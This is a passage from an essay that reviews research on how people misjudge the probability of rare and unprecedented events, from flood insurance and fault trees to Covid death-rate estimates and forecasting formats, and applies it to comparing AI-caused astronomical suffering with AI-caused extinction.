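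The researchers also ran laboratory games in which people decided whether to insure against losses of various sizes and probabilities. Participants mostly insured against likely small losses but not against unlikely large ones. Kunreuther and colleagues concluded that people don't think about a potential loss unless its probability is above some threshold. The researchers gave participants the odds, so participants can't have been underestimating them. Their choices are evidence that people neglect improbable disasters, which is a different failing from the one Daniel describes, though both lead to the same behavior.

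The effect of a recent disaster also varies. Slovic and colleagues report that sales of earthquake insurance rise sharply after an earthquake and then fall as memories fade. But after the San Fernando earthquake of 1971, even an intensive sales campaign persuaded few Californians to buy it.

### Why a small sample misses rare events

Someone who remembered every year of their life perfectly would still tend to underrate rare events, because a short record usually contains none. Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on each occasion and a person observes 20 occasions. The chance that it doesn't happen on a given occasion is 0.99, so the chance that it never happens is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 82%. For an event with probability *p* and a record of *n* occasions, the formula is:

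chance of seeing none = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose an event has a 1% chance of happening on each of 20 occasions, and people estimate that chance from how often they have seen the event. About 82% of them would never see it and would estimate zero. Roughly one in six would see it once and estimate 5%, which is five times too high, and the remaining 2% or so would see it more than once and estimate higher still. A small sample therefore makes most people's estimates too low and a few people's much too high, even though the estimates average exactly 1%. A person would need 69 occasions for an even chance of seeing the event at least once, and 299 for a 95% chance.

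Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, tested how this affects people's choices. They asked 100 students in Israel to choose between pairs of gambles. Half read the odds on a screen. The other half saw two buttons and could press each as often as they liked to see a random outcome from its gamble. They then chose one to play for real, at two cents a point. The table shows how many students in each group chose gamble A, which always had the slightly higher average payoff.

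| Gamble A | Gamble B | Rare event | Chose A after reading the odds | Chose A after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of winning 4 | Win 3 for certain | Winning nothing in A | 36% | 88% |
| 20% chance of winning 4 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 4 in A | 64% | 44% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 10% chance of losing 32 | Losing 32 in B | 64% | 28% |
| Lose 3 for certain | 80% chance of losing 4 | Losing nothing in B | 28% | 56% |
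| 10% chance of winning 32 | Win 3 for certain | Winning 32 in A | 48% | 20% |
| 2.5% chance of winning 32 | 25% chance of winning 3 | Winning 32 in A | 64% | 12% |

In all six problems, the students who sampled chose as if they gave the rare event less weight than the students who read the odds did. The difference between the two groups averaged 36 percentage points and was small enough to be due to chance only in the second problem. The third problem most closely resembles a disaster. Most students who read that gamble B carried a 10% risk of losing 32 points avoided it, but most who learned about it by pressing a button chose it.

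The students stopped sampling early, after a median of 15 draws per problem, or about seven from each button, and 78% of them saw the rare event less often than its probability implied. In the fifth problem, 18 of the 25 students never drew the 32-point prize. This affected their choices. Of the 19 who drew the prize less often than its probability implied, only one chose the gamble that offered it, compared with four of the other six.

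### Whether anything remains besides sampling

These results have two possible explanations. Students may have weighed what they saw sensibly but not seen enough, or they may also have given too little weight to the rare events they did see. Hertwig and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. The average payoffs in the later half of a student's draws predicted 75% of final choices, against 59% for the earlier half. If people rely mostly on their latest observations, they will neglect rare events even with a long record, because those observations are unlikely to include one.

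*A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap* (Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, 2018) combined studies with more than 70,000 choices by over 6,000 people. People chose differently when they learned about gambles from experience than when they read a description. This difference was robust, although its size depended on the kind of gamble. The main cause was that people stopped sampling before they had seen every possible outcome, but part of the difference persisted in studies that nearly eliminated this problem.

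Researchers disagree about whether people who learn from experience underweight rare events for reasons beyond unlucky samples. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that they do. Glöckner, Hilbig and colleagues, in *The reversed description-experience gap*, reach the opposite conclusion from two reanalyses and three new experiments. Once they controlled for sampling biases, rare events had more influence on people who had learned from experience than on people who had read the odds.

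Daniel's premise depends only on the part that nobody disputes. If an event has never happened, nobody's sample contains an instance of it, so it doesn't matter how much weight people would have given one. But such a sample leads people to underestimate the risk only if they take it at face value. Someone who remembers that a 1% risk on each occasion will usually produce no event in 20 occasions won't conclude that the risk is zero.

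### Possibilities missing from the list

People can also estimate a risk by listing the ways it might happen, which doesn't require any memory of the event. But they still underrate the ways they leave off the list.

Engineers use diagrams called fault trees to sort the possible causes of a failure into branches. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, in *Fault Trees* (1978), used one for a car that won't start, with six named branches (battery, fuel system, starting system, ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief) and a seventh for all other problems. Students estimated how many of every 100 failures belonged to each branch. Some saw a diagram without the starting system, ignition and mischief branches, and the instructions warned them that the named categories probably didn't cover everything.

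Students who saw the full diagram attributed 7.8% of failures to "all other problems" and 39% to the three branches that the shorter diagram left out. Students with the shorter diagram should therefore have put 46.8% under "all other problems", but they put only about twice the 7.8% there and assigned most of the missing failures to the branches they could see. Slovic and colleagues write that "what was out of sight was effectively out of mind." In a second experiment, people with a shortened diagram also thought a car was less likely to fail to start. Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience were hardly better than the students at noticing the omissions, even though they must have dealt with many faulty ignitions.

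*Fault Trees* also reports that people gave a cause more weight when the diagram split it into two branches, but that just adding more detail had little effect.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people put too little under "all other problems". The missing causes may not come to mind, which is the availability heuristic again. People may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to and count it under one of the listed branches. Or they may trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important. That trust is fairly reasonable, and if it is the explanation, the results reflect people's faith in experts more than the limits of their imagination.

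All three explanations could apply to a list of what advanced AI might do. If the list includes extinction, dictatorship and mass unemployment but not astronomical suffering, readers will probably assign too little probability to astronomical suffering. They will probably also underrate ways AI could cause extinction that nobody has thought to list, so the experiments alone don't imply that people underrate astronomical suffering more than extinction.

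### Many unlikely routes to one outcome

Even with a complete list of possible events, people tend to combine the probabilities wrongly. Yudkowsky describes the general finding that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If seven independent events each have a probability of 10%, the chance that none happens is 0.9^7, or about 48%, so the chance that at least one happens is about 52%.

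In an experiment Tversky and Kahneman described in 1974, people could bet on drawing a red marble at least once in seven tries from a bag with 10% red marbles, or in a single try from a bag with 50% red. They preferred the single try, although it was slightly less likely to win. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people start from the 10% chance of success on one try and don't adjust it upward enough.

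Similarly, a flood with a 1% chance of occurring each year has a 22% chance of occurring at least once in 25 years. Kunreuther and colleagues recommended that officials describe the risk over 10 or 25 years, so that a danger people would otherwise ignore might seem likely enough to think about.

Daniel gives several routes by which AI could cause astronomical suffering, and someone who considers only the most familiar one will underestimate the overall probability. How much this matters depends on how probable the other routes are. Seven independent routes with a 1% chance each give a 6.8% chance that at least one occurs, but if each has a one-in-a-million chance, the total is only about seven in a million. People also overestimate the chance that a series of likely steps within a single route will all happen. Seven independent steps with a 90% chance each will all happen only 48% of the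 time.

### Disasters that allow no second attempt

People on flood plains can at least learn from a flood once it has happened. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) argues that people misjudge and mishandle catastrophic risks so rare that nobody gets that chance. The title plays on the tragedy of the commons, in which people who share a resource such as a fishery each have a reason to take too much, until little is left for anyone. Societies can often solve that problem because they see the damage, learn from it and agree on rules.

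Wiener blames three things. One is the "unavailability heuristic", where people disregard risks that nothing in their experience brings to mind. Another is "mass numbing", where concern fails to grow in proportion to the number of victims. The third is "underdeterrence". The prospect of a lawsuit or a lost election usually makes companies and politicians more careful, but it does little to deter them if the disaster would also wipe out the courts and the voters.

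Only the first of these concerns probability. Mass numbing and underdeterrence would lead to neglect even if everyone knew the exact odds, so society's low spending on preventing a catastrophe is weak evidence that people think it improbable.

Wiener argues that the best reason to take precautions is the inability to learn from experience, more than uncertainty itself. A society can usually start with a modest response to an uncertain risk and correct it after the first accident. He also warns that careless precautions can set the wrong priorities or make some other catastrophe more likely.

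The public tends to worry more than experts about dangers people have experienced. Wiener expects the reverse for the rarest catastrophes, because experts depend less on memory. Researchers can check this prediction. If experts do worry more, that would fit Daniel's premise but wouldn't prove it, because people who already find a risk alarming are more likely to become experts on it.

### From rare events to unprecedented ones

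Nearly all the events in this research, like the causes of death in the earlier surveys, have happened to somebody. A flood larger than any in living memory is new to the town, but other towns have had floods of that size, and hydrologists can estimate its probability from smaller floods on the same river. Kates observed that people failed to extrapolate from these smaller floods, which are partial precedents for the larger one. Yudkowsky extends the finding to human extinction, which takes the extrapolation much further.

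Each year without a flood is some evidence that the river rarely floods, even if people make too much of it. But the centuries without astronomical suffering caused by AI are very little evidence about its probability, because for nearly all of that time there were no AI systems to cause it.

The students who never drew the 32-point prize also did not know it existed. Daniel's audience had just heard a talk about s-risks, so they had a description but no experience. *A Description–Experience Framework of the Psychology of Risk* (Hertwig and Wulff, 2021) applies the distinction between learning from description and learning from experience to large-scale dangers such as pandemics and cyberwarfare. People who read about a small probability often give it too much weight in their choices, which makes it harder to predict whether they will underrate or overrate s-risks.

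## Why described and imagined events are often overrated

Kahneman and Tversky's *Prospect Theory* (1979) is the best-known account of how people treat small probabilities they are told. In one problem, 72 people chose between a 1-in-1,000 chance of winning 5,000 Israeli pounds and a certain gain of 5. The two options are worth the same on average, but 72% took the gamble. When the same amounts were losses, 83% preferred to lose 5 for certain. The first choice is like buying a lottery ticket and the second is like buying insurance, and in both cases people treat a 1-in-1,000 chance as if it were larger.

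### Small probabilities on paper

According to the theory, people don't multiply the value of an outcome by its probability. They multiply it by a decision weight, which is too large for small probabilities and too small for large ones. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman proposed a formula for the weight of a probability *p*:

w(p) = p^c ÷ [p^c + (1 − p)^c]^(1/c)

If *c* is 1, the weight equals the probability. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that a typical person has a *c* of 0.69 for losses. At that value, a 1% chance of a loss has a weight of about 4%, a 0.1% chance has about 0.8%, and a 90% chance has only about 77%.

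People underrate rare outcomes when they learn from experience, probably because a small sample often doesn't include them, while a written description always does.

However, decision weights are different from beliefs, and someone who overpays to avoid a 1% risk may know the odds, like the players in Kunreuther's insurance games. Prospect theory therefore counts only indirectly against Daniel's premise, which is about beliefs. The theory also starts from a stated probability, and nobody can look up the probability of an s-risk.

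The smooth curve also breaks down for extremely small probabilities, which Kahneman and Tversky thought people either ignore or exaggerate. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, suggest that people usually treat a very unlikely event as if it had no chance of happening, but give it too much weight once somebody asks them to think about it. The institute calls this a "Heisenberg effect" because measuring changes the result. If that is right, a survey can't easily detect the neglect that Daniel describes, because a person who has never considered astronomical suffering behaves as if its probability were zero but might answer 5% when an interviewer asks.

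### Picturing an outcome

In *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, Carroll (1978) asked 97 students before the 1976 US presidential election to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory rated it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory did. Earlier researchers had found a similar effect when people explained a hypothetical event, and thought the effect arose because explaining the event supplied causes for it. But in Carroll's study, students who also explained the outcome answered no differently from those who only imagined it. Carroll therefore attributed the effect to the availability heuristic, since imagining an event makes it easier to bring to mind.

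The effect was inconsistent even in Carroll's work. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a college football team that had won the previous championship. Students who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major bowl game, but the two groups did not differ in their predictions of the team's season record.

Other researchers found the effect with more personal events. *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 1985) describes a study in which people imagined winning a contest or being arrested, and then believed more strongly that the event could happen to them. Homeowners who imagined enjoying cable television were also more likely to subscribe when a company later offered it.

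Sherman and colleagues tested how struggling to imagine an event affects how likely people think it is. They told students about an illness that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that were easy to picture, such as muscle aches and severe headaches. Others read about vaguer or more hidden symptoms, such as disorientation and an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the same symptoms, those who imagined having the easy-to-picture ones thought they were more likely to catch the illness, and those who tried to imagine the hard-to-picture ones thought they were less likely to.

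Difficulty has the same effect when people search their memories, as in the experiment on assertiveness. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* describes a health version by Rothman and Schwarz, in which people with no family history of heart disease felt less vulnerable after recalling eight things they did that increased their risk than after recalling three.

Asking people to picture an s-risk could therefore make it seem more or less likely. Trillions of programs that suffer in ways no human has experienced are much harder to picture than one humanlike mind such as Greta's, and someone who tries and fails to picture them may become more skeptical than someone who never tried.

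Imagining a danger may also fail to make it seem riskier when people already have a vivid picture of it. In *A Terrible Future* (2019), people who imagined future terrorist attacks rated terrorism no riskier than a control group did. The paper suggests that news coverage had already given everyone a clear picture of an attack. It found no sign that people had dismissed the imagined attacks as unrealistic, since how realistic the attacks seemed was unrelated to how risky people thought terrorism was. If films have already given most people a picture of machines killing everyone, another description of AI-caused extinction may not make it seem riskier either.

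### When detail makes a story convincing

Adding detail to a story makes it easier to picture but less likely to come true. By the conjunction rule of probability theory, two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. People break this rule when they judge a story more likely because an added detail fits it, an error called the conjunction fallacy.

In the classic demonstration, Tversky and Kahneman described Linda to 88 students as an outspoken philosophy graduate who had protested against discrimination and nuclear power. 89% of the students ranked "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" as more probable than "bank teller". Some critics think the students took "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist, which would make their answers reasonable.

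Yudkowsky replies with an experiment that leaves less room for that reading. Tversky and Kahneman told 125 students that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times. Each student bet on one of several sequences and would win $25 if it came up. One sequence was red, green, red, red, red. Another added a green at the front, which made it look more typical of a mostly green die, and 65% of the students bet on it. But the longer sequence can't come up without the shorter one, so these students gave up some of their chance of winning.

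Professional forecasters made a similar mistake about world politics. At a congress on forecasting in 1982, one group of analysts estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the probability that this would happen and that the Soviet Union would also invade Poland. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the suspension with an invasion.

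The two estimates can't both be right, but the experiment doesn't show which group was further from the truth. The analysts who weren't told about an invasion may have estimated too low because they didn't think of it, though it would be a good reason to break off relations. Or the second group may have found the story of an invasion so coherent that they forgot how unlikely one was.

People can make the same error with a detailed story about AI, whether it ends in extinction or in astronomical suffering. Yudkowsky adds that detailed reassurance can mislead people too. If somebody says a technology is safe because of five safeguards that all have to work, each safeguard makes the story sound more convincing but also adds a way for it to be wrong.

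People will even pay more for less protection if its description is more specific. Yudkowsky reports a 1993 study in which Johnson and colleagues asked business students who were about to travel to Bangkok how much they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, the students offered $17.19 to cover the flight home, $13.90 to cover both flights, and $7.44 to cover the whole trip, even though the last policy includes everything the other two do.

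### Unpacking an event

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) gives a general explanation for such results. It holds that people judge the probability of a description, not of the event itself, so two descriptions of one event can get different answers. Each description brings to mind some amount of support, meaning the strength of the evidence for it. People then compare the support for a hypothesis A with the support for its alternative B:

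judged probability of A = s(A) ÷ [s(A) + s(B)]

Unpacking an event means listing the specific ways it could happen instead of naming it as a whole. The theory predicts that an unpacked description will usually get more support, because the list reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked and makes the others more prominent. Suppose the words "AI causes astronomical suffering" bring to mind 1 unit of support, against 99 for the alternative, so the judged probability is 1%. If a list of four routes brings to mind 0.8 units for each, the total support is 3.2 and the judged probability rises to 3.2 ÷ (3.2 + 99), or about 3.1%.

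Tversky and Koehler tested this with causes of death. On average, students attributed 58% of American deaths to natural causes. When students judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, their answers added up to 73%. Unpacking unnatural causes into accidents, homicide and other unnatural causes raised the total from 32% to 53%. The true shares were about 92% natural and 8% unnatural. Unpacking raised both estimates, which made the one for natural causes more accurate and the one for unnatural causes, already too high, less accurate.

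Sloman and colleagues found an exception in *Typical Versus Atypical Unpacking and Superadditive Probability Judgment* (2004). They asked people for a single probability for a whole list, not separate ones to add up. Replacing "disease" as a cause of death with a list of typical diseases followed by "any other disease" made little difference. But people gave a lower probability when the list named less typical causes of death, such as pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis, even though it still ended with "any other disease" and so covered the same deaths.

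One explanation is that people who hear "disease" already think of typical cases such as cancer. Naming less typical diseases draws their attention away from those cases, and the catch-all at the end of the list doesn't bring it back.

How someone presents the routes to an s-risk could therefore affect readers' estimates as much as the number of routes does. If readers estimate each route separately and add up the results, the total will probably be higher than their estimate for an s-risk with no routes listed. If they read the whole list and give one estimate, a list that begins with paperclip machines running cruel simulations may lower it. An s-risk has no familiar typical case, so it is hard to predict which examples readers would find weak.

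### Experts whose probabilities added up to more than one

The psychologist Philip Tetlock looked for the same effect among specialists in exercises described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Experts considered possible futures for Canada, where Quebec might have seceded, and for Japan. They judged the probability of each broad outcome and worked through detailed scenarios that could lead to it. Only one of the outcomes could happen, so the probabilities should have added up to one, but after the experts had worked through the scenarios, the total was well above one.

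Each scenario made its own outcome seem more likely, and the experts did not lower their estimates for the other outcomes to compensate. Tetlock sorts experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many ideas and distrust grand theories. Foxes generally made better forecasts, but the scenarios inflated their estimates more. They were more willing to take each new scenario seriously, which improves forecasts when the scenarios are few and well-founded but worsens them when someone supplies a dozen.

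When forecasters give mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%, they can scale them down. For example, probabilities of 60%, 50% and 40% total 150%, and dividing each by 1.5 gives 40%, 33% and 27%. This makes the numbers consistent but not necessarily accurate, and it works only if the list includes every possible outcome. Discussions of how AI might cause a catastrophe rarely describe the futures without one in the same detail. Inflated probabilities for a few disasters can then go unnoticed, because they can still add up to much less than 100%.

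### How people judged Covid

In *Imagining the Future*, Bordalo, Burro and colleagues (2024) surveyed 4,525 Americans about Covid while it was still new. They ran the survey in three waves between May and December 2020, before vaccines were available. Participants estimated how many of 1,000 infected people in a given group would die. The median estimate was 3.3% and the mean was 8.6%, while scientific estimates at the time were about 0.68%.

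Participants' expectations varied widely, and the differences did not match the differences in their actual risks. The table shows what the youngest and oldest participants expected for people like themselves.

| Age of participant | Mean estimate of own risk of death if infected | Median estimate | Scientific estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 30 | 8% | 2% | 0.01% |
| Over 68 | 3.6% | 1% | 4.7% |

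Bordalo and colleagues point out that prospect theory can't explain this pattern, because it predicts that everyone will overweight small risks. Participants' estimates also varied with experiences that gave them no information about how deadly the new virus was. Those who had recently been in hospital for reasons unrelated to the virus put the death rate for the general public at 11.8%, while the other participants put it at 7.9%.

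Bordalo and colleagues explain these results with a model of memory. When people think about a new danger, they recall earlier experiences that resemble it and use them to imagine it. The easier this is, the more likely the danger seems. But memories also compete, and recalling one blocks others. If S is how similar a memory is to the new event and σ is the chance that the memory enables someone to imagine it, the estimate based on memory is:

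estimate = sum of (S × σ) over all memories ÷ sum of S over all memories

Someone might have two relevant memories. One is a relative's death from pneumonia, with a similarity of 0.5 and a 20% chance of helping them imagine a death from Covid. The other is a dangerous job, with a similarity of 0.1 and no chance of helping. Weighting each chance by similarity gives an estimate of (0.5 × 0.2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.1), or about 17%. If the person has four more memories like the dangerous job, the estimate falls to 0.1 ÷ 1.0, or 10%. This could be why older people were less worried. They had survived many other troubles, and memories of those troubles lowered their estimates.

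The surveys mostly fit the model. People who had survived Covid expected it to kill a larger share of those infected than other people did, perhaps because they could more easily imagine a worse case. People who had had other serious illnesses or injuries also gave higher estimates, while those who had experienced poverty, military service or other hardships that had little to do with health gave lower ones. Having four of these hardships rather than none was associated with as large a drop in estimates as having 17,000 fewer Covid deaths in the participant's state.

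Correlations in a survey can have other causes, so Bordalo and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they prompted some participants to recall particular experiences before estimating the risk of a severe cyberattack. Recalling an experience raised the estimate more if the experience resembled a cyberattack, even when it had nothing to do with computers. Recalling an experience also weakened the influence of participants' other memories, as the model predicts.

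People may have overestimated Covid's death rate partly for simpler reasons. By late May 2020 the United States had recorded about six deaths for every 100 confirmed cases, because testing missed most mild infections. Someone who repeated that figure from the news would have greatly overestimated the true death rate without imagining anything. The question also made it hard for young people to give a low enough answer, since one death in 1,000 is already ten times the scientific estimate for their age group. Neither point explains why people who overestimated the number of Americans with red hair also gave higher death rates for Covid. Bordalo and colleagues take the red-hair answers as a sign of how much a person relies on imagination instead of statistics, though those answers may partly reflect a habit of writing down large numbers.

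In the full model, people sometimes recall a correct statistic and report it, and otherwise rely on their memories. Nobody has a statistic for astronomical suffering caused by AI, so an intuitive estimate has to come from memories of other things. The model predicts that people with no precedent to recall can overestimate a rare event if they have seen something similar enough. It also predicts that two people who know the same amount about AI may disagree sharply because one has visited a factory farm and the other has spent years working with harmless software.

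### Five percent or one in 15 million

The most direct evidence on how people judge an unprecedented catastrophe comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked 912 American college graduates the same questions about human extinction it had asked experts and skilled forecasters in a tournament. When the graduates answered with a percentage, their median estimates were a 5% chance of human extinction by 2100 and a 2% chance of extinction caused by AI by then.

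The institute then asked people from the same sample again, but first showed them the odds of some familiar events, including a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning and a 1-in-10-million chance that a random newborn will become US president. This time they gave their answers in the form "1 in X". The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. Those are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower than the original estimates, respectively.

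Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discusses the result in Rodriguez and Harris's interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024). Karger thinks people who give a low percentage often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. For example, he recalls a journalist asking Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, for the probability that AI would cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and suggested 15%.

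The lower figures aren't necessarily better. In a follow-up, the institute removed the rarest events from the list of examples, and several people chose the lowest odds that remained. They may have had no particular number in mind and only wanted to say that extinction was very unlikely. A percentage scale creates a similar problem in the other direction, because people who want to give a very low figure may choose 1%, the smallest whole number above zero.

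Familiar examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked the interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, to estimate the chance that an American dies from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she thought stings were probably a slightly more common cause of death.

The test changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered more. Both formats have known drawbacks. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) recommends against percentages for probabilities below 1%, where they need awkward decimals. It also warns that people comparing "1 in 500" with "1 in 700" may think the second is more likely because 700 is the larger number. Anyone who made that mistake when filling in the blank would have written a large number to express a high risk. Asking for percentages alongside examples of very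 rare events, or for odds alongside common ones such as rolling a five, would separate the two effects.

Karger said in 2024 that the institute had not yet tried the second format on experts or skilled forecasters. They probably have firmer views and more practice with probabilities, so the format may affect them less. But even if the effect were a thousand times weaker than it was on the public, it would change their estimates by a factor of several hundred.

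The change of format enormously changed people's estimates of the risk of extinction from AI and from any cause, but barely changed the ratio between them. People thought extinction from any cause was 2.5 times as likely as extinction from AI in the first format, and twice as likely in the second. They may have a better sense of which of two risks is larger than of how large either one is, although this is only one pair of questions, and one of the risks includes the other.

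### Which error to expect

People may overestimate or underestimate the probability of an unprecedented event, depending on how they learned about it, how it was described, and how easily they can picture it.

| Condition | Expected effect on the judgment |
|---|---|
| People rely on their own experience, which contains no instance | Too low, unless they allow for the small sample |
| People read a small stated probability | Too much weight in their choices, or none at all if it is extremely small |
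| The description names the event as a whole | Lower, because people overlook some of the ways it could happen |
| People judge each way separately and add up the results | Higher, and possibly more than 100% for a full set of outcomes |
| People give one estimate for a list of untypical cases | Lower than for the event named as a whole |
| People picture the event easily | Higher, unless it was already vivid |
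| People try to picture the event and fail | Lower than if they had only read about it |

"Higher" and "lower" in the table mean higher or lower than the same people would otherwise have estimated. An estimate that starts far below the truth can rise a lot and still be too low, as happened with natural causes of death. Researchers could check people's Covid estimates against a death rate, but they have no such rate for AI-caused extinction or astronomical suffering. They can therefore see which way an estimate moves, but not whether it has moved closer to the truth.

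Several of these conditions often apply at once. Someone who has never heard of s-risks will probably give them no thought. At a talk like Daniel's, they hear a description, a list of routes and a vivid story about Greta, which all tend to raise their estimate of how likely s-risks are. If they then try to picture the suffering of 10²⁵ alien minds, their estimate may fall again. The experiments mostly changed one condition at a time, so we can't use them to predict that person's final estimate.

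## Whether correcting for the missing precedent changes the comparison

Daniel's point about missing precedents also applies to extinction, the risk he compares s-risks with. Yudkowsky had earlier suggested that people may underestimate the risk of human extinction because "humanity has never yet encountered an extinction event". AI has never caused either extinction or astronomical suffering. If people underrate both risks for the same reason, correcting for it should raise both estimates and may not change how they compare.

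### Correcting two estimates at once

Let b be the fraction of the true probability that intuition reports. If b is 0.1, an event with a true probability of 1% seems to have a probability of 0.1%, and dividing the judged probability by b recovers the true one. With b_S for AI-related s-risks and b_E for AI-caused extinction, the probability ratio is:

true ratio = judged ratio × (b_E ÷ b_S)

Suppose someone puts the s-risk at 0.1% and extinction at 2%, a ratio of 0.05. If both estimates are half the true probabilities, the true probabilities are 0.2% and 4%, and the ratio is still 0.05. This person should worry more about both risks but has no reason to change the comparison between them.

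The ratio changes only if the two biases differ. If b_S is 0.1 and b_E is 0.5, the same judgments become 1% for s-risks and 4% for extinction, and the ratio rises to 0.25. If b_S is 0.5 and b_E is 0.1, they become 0.2% and 20%, and the ratio falls to 0.01. The psychology therefore helps Daniel's comparison only if people underrate s-risks more than extinction.

A very low ratio would rise substantially only if people underrated s-risks far more than they underrated extinction. To raise it from one in a thousand to one in ten, b_E has to be a hundred times b_S. If people's intuitive estimate of extinction is half the true probability, their estimate of an s-risk would have to be only a two-hundredth of the true probability.

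The formula works only for small probabilities. If someone judges extinction to be 30% likely and b_E is 0.1, the formula gives a probability of 300%. Correcting the odds instead avoids this. A 30% probability is odds of 3 to 7, and multiplying them by ten gives 30 to 7, or about 81%.

The two corrections also aren't independent, because an AI that kills everyone may go on to cause astronomical suffering. Suppose a person gives extinction a 2% chance, thinks astronomical suffering would follow it 5% of the time, and sees a further 0.1% chance of such suffering without extinction. The probability of astronomical suffering is then 0.2%, and its ratio to the probability of extinction is 0.1. If the true probability of extinction is 4%, the probability of astronomical suffering rises to 0.3%, and the ratio falls to 0.075 instead of halving.

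The correction is also meant for gut feelings. Someone who reached 0.1% by working through the possible routes has already replaced much of their intuition with argument, so dividing by b would correct the same error twice.

### Which risk people underrate more

Nobody can measure b_S or b_E directly, because that would require knowing the true probabilities. So the case for a difference between them has to rest on indirect arguments.

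Extinction has more partial precedents than astronomical suffering does. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) reports that over 99% of species that ever existed have died out. Our own ancestors probably drove some other human species to extinction. In those cases a more capable species displaced a less capable one, which is roughly what people fear from AI. The closest partial precedent for astronomical suffering is factory farming, which many people don't consider a catastrophe.

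A partial precedent can only affect intuition if people know about it. Yudkowsky mentions the eruption of the Toba supervolcano more than 70,000 years ago, which may have left only a few thousand humans alive. It happened long before writing, so nobody remembers it. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues doubt that it came so close to ending humanity. Communities in South Africa thrived before and after the eruption, and most of our great ape relatives show no sign of a population crash at the time.

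Fiction probably makes extinction easier to picture than astronomical suffering, but it can also make a risk less respectable. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, write that existential risk from AI first became a popular idea through science fiction, and that sensational media coverage based on it has put some academics off the subject. Governments still sometimes act on vivid stories. Yudkowsky cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who complained that the United States was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism and taking resources from emergency services that could respond to any disaster.

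The resemblance between s-risks and hell could raise or lower people's estimates of how likely s-risks are, because hell gives them a vivid picture of the suffering but no reason to expect AI to cause it.

People can overlook routes to either outcome. Yudkowsky points out that extinction could come from any known threat or from "some other cause which none of us foresaw". If someone thinks of three of six equally likely routes to extinction, b_E is about 0.5. If they think of only one of four equally likely routes to an s-risk, b_S is about 0.25, and the correction doubles the ratio of s-risk probability to extinction probability.

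People also tend to overestimate the probability of long chains of likely steps, which has the opposite effect and can raise b above 1. If a six-step route has a true probability of 12% and someone guesses 50%, their b is more than 4, so the correction would lower their estimate. If routes to astronomical suffering have more steps than routes to extinction, someone who has just heard a convincing story about a route to astronomical suffering may overestimate the probability of that suffering.

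Finally, people may avoid a subject because it frightens them. Endless torment is arguably more frightening than death, so avoidance could affect s-risks more than extinction. But people who avoid a subject don't necessarily think it improbable, and some may avoid it because they find it plausible. The studies of floods and causes of death can't settle this, because they recorded people's answers and not which subjects they avoided.

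Among specialists, b_E might even be above 1. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) gives several reasons why published estimates of AI extinction risk may be too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and those who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. One common scoring rule also imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives a probability of zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the high end of their range. If specialists report twice the true probability of extinction and half the true probability of an s-risk, the true ratio is four times the one they report. But s-risk specialists chose their subject too, and may overestimate its probability for the same reasons.

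The general public probably underrates s-risks more than extinction, mainly because most people have seen machines wipe out humanity on screen but have never thought about s-risks. That reasoning is as consistent with a difference of a factor of two as with a factor of a hundred, though, and it is unclear which risk is underrated more among people who have studied both.

### What an empty record supports

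One could also ignore intuition instead of correcting it, and estimate the probability from the historical record. The record contains no case of either outcome, but statisticians have ways to estimate the probability of events that have not yet occurred.

The best known goes back to the 18th-century mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who wanted to know how confident we should be that the sun will rise tomorrow. His "rule of succession" starts by treating every possible value of the unknown probability *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The chance of *n* trials without the event is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so an empty record makes low values of *p* more credible and high values less so. Averaging *p* with these new weights gives the chance of the event on the next trial:

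estimate = ∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

Both integrals run from 0 to 1. After eight trials without the event, the estimated probability of the event is 1 in 10, and further trials without it lower the estimate but never bring it to zero.

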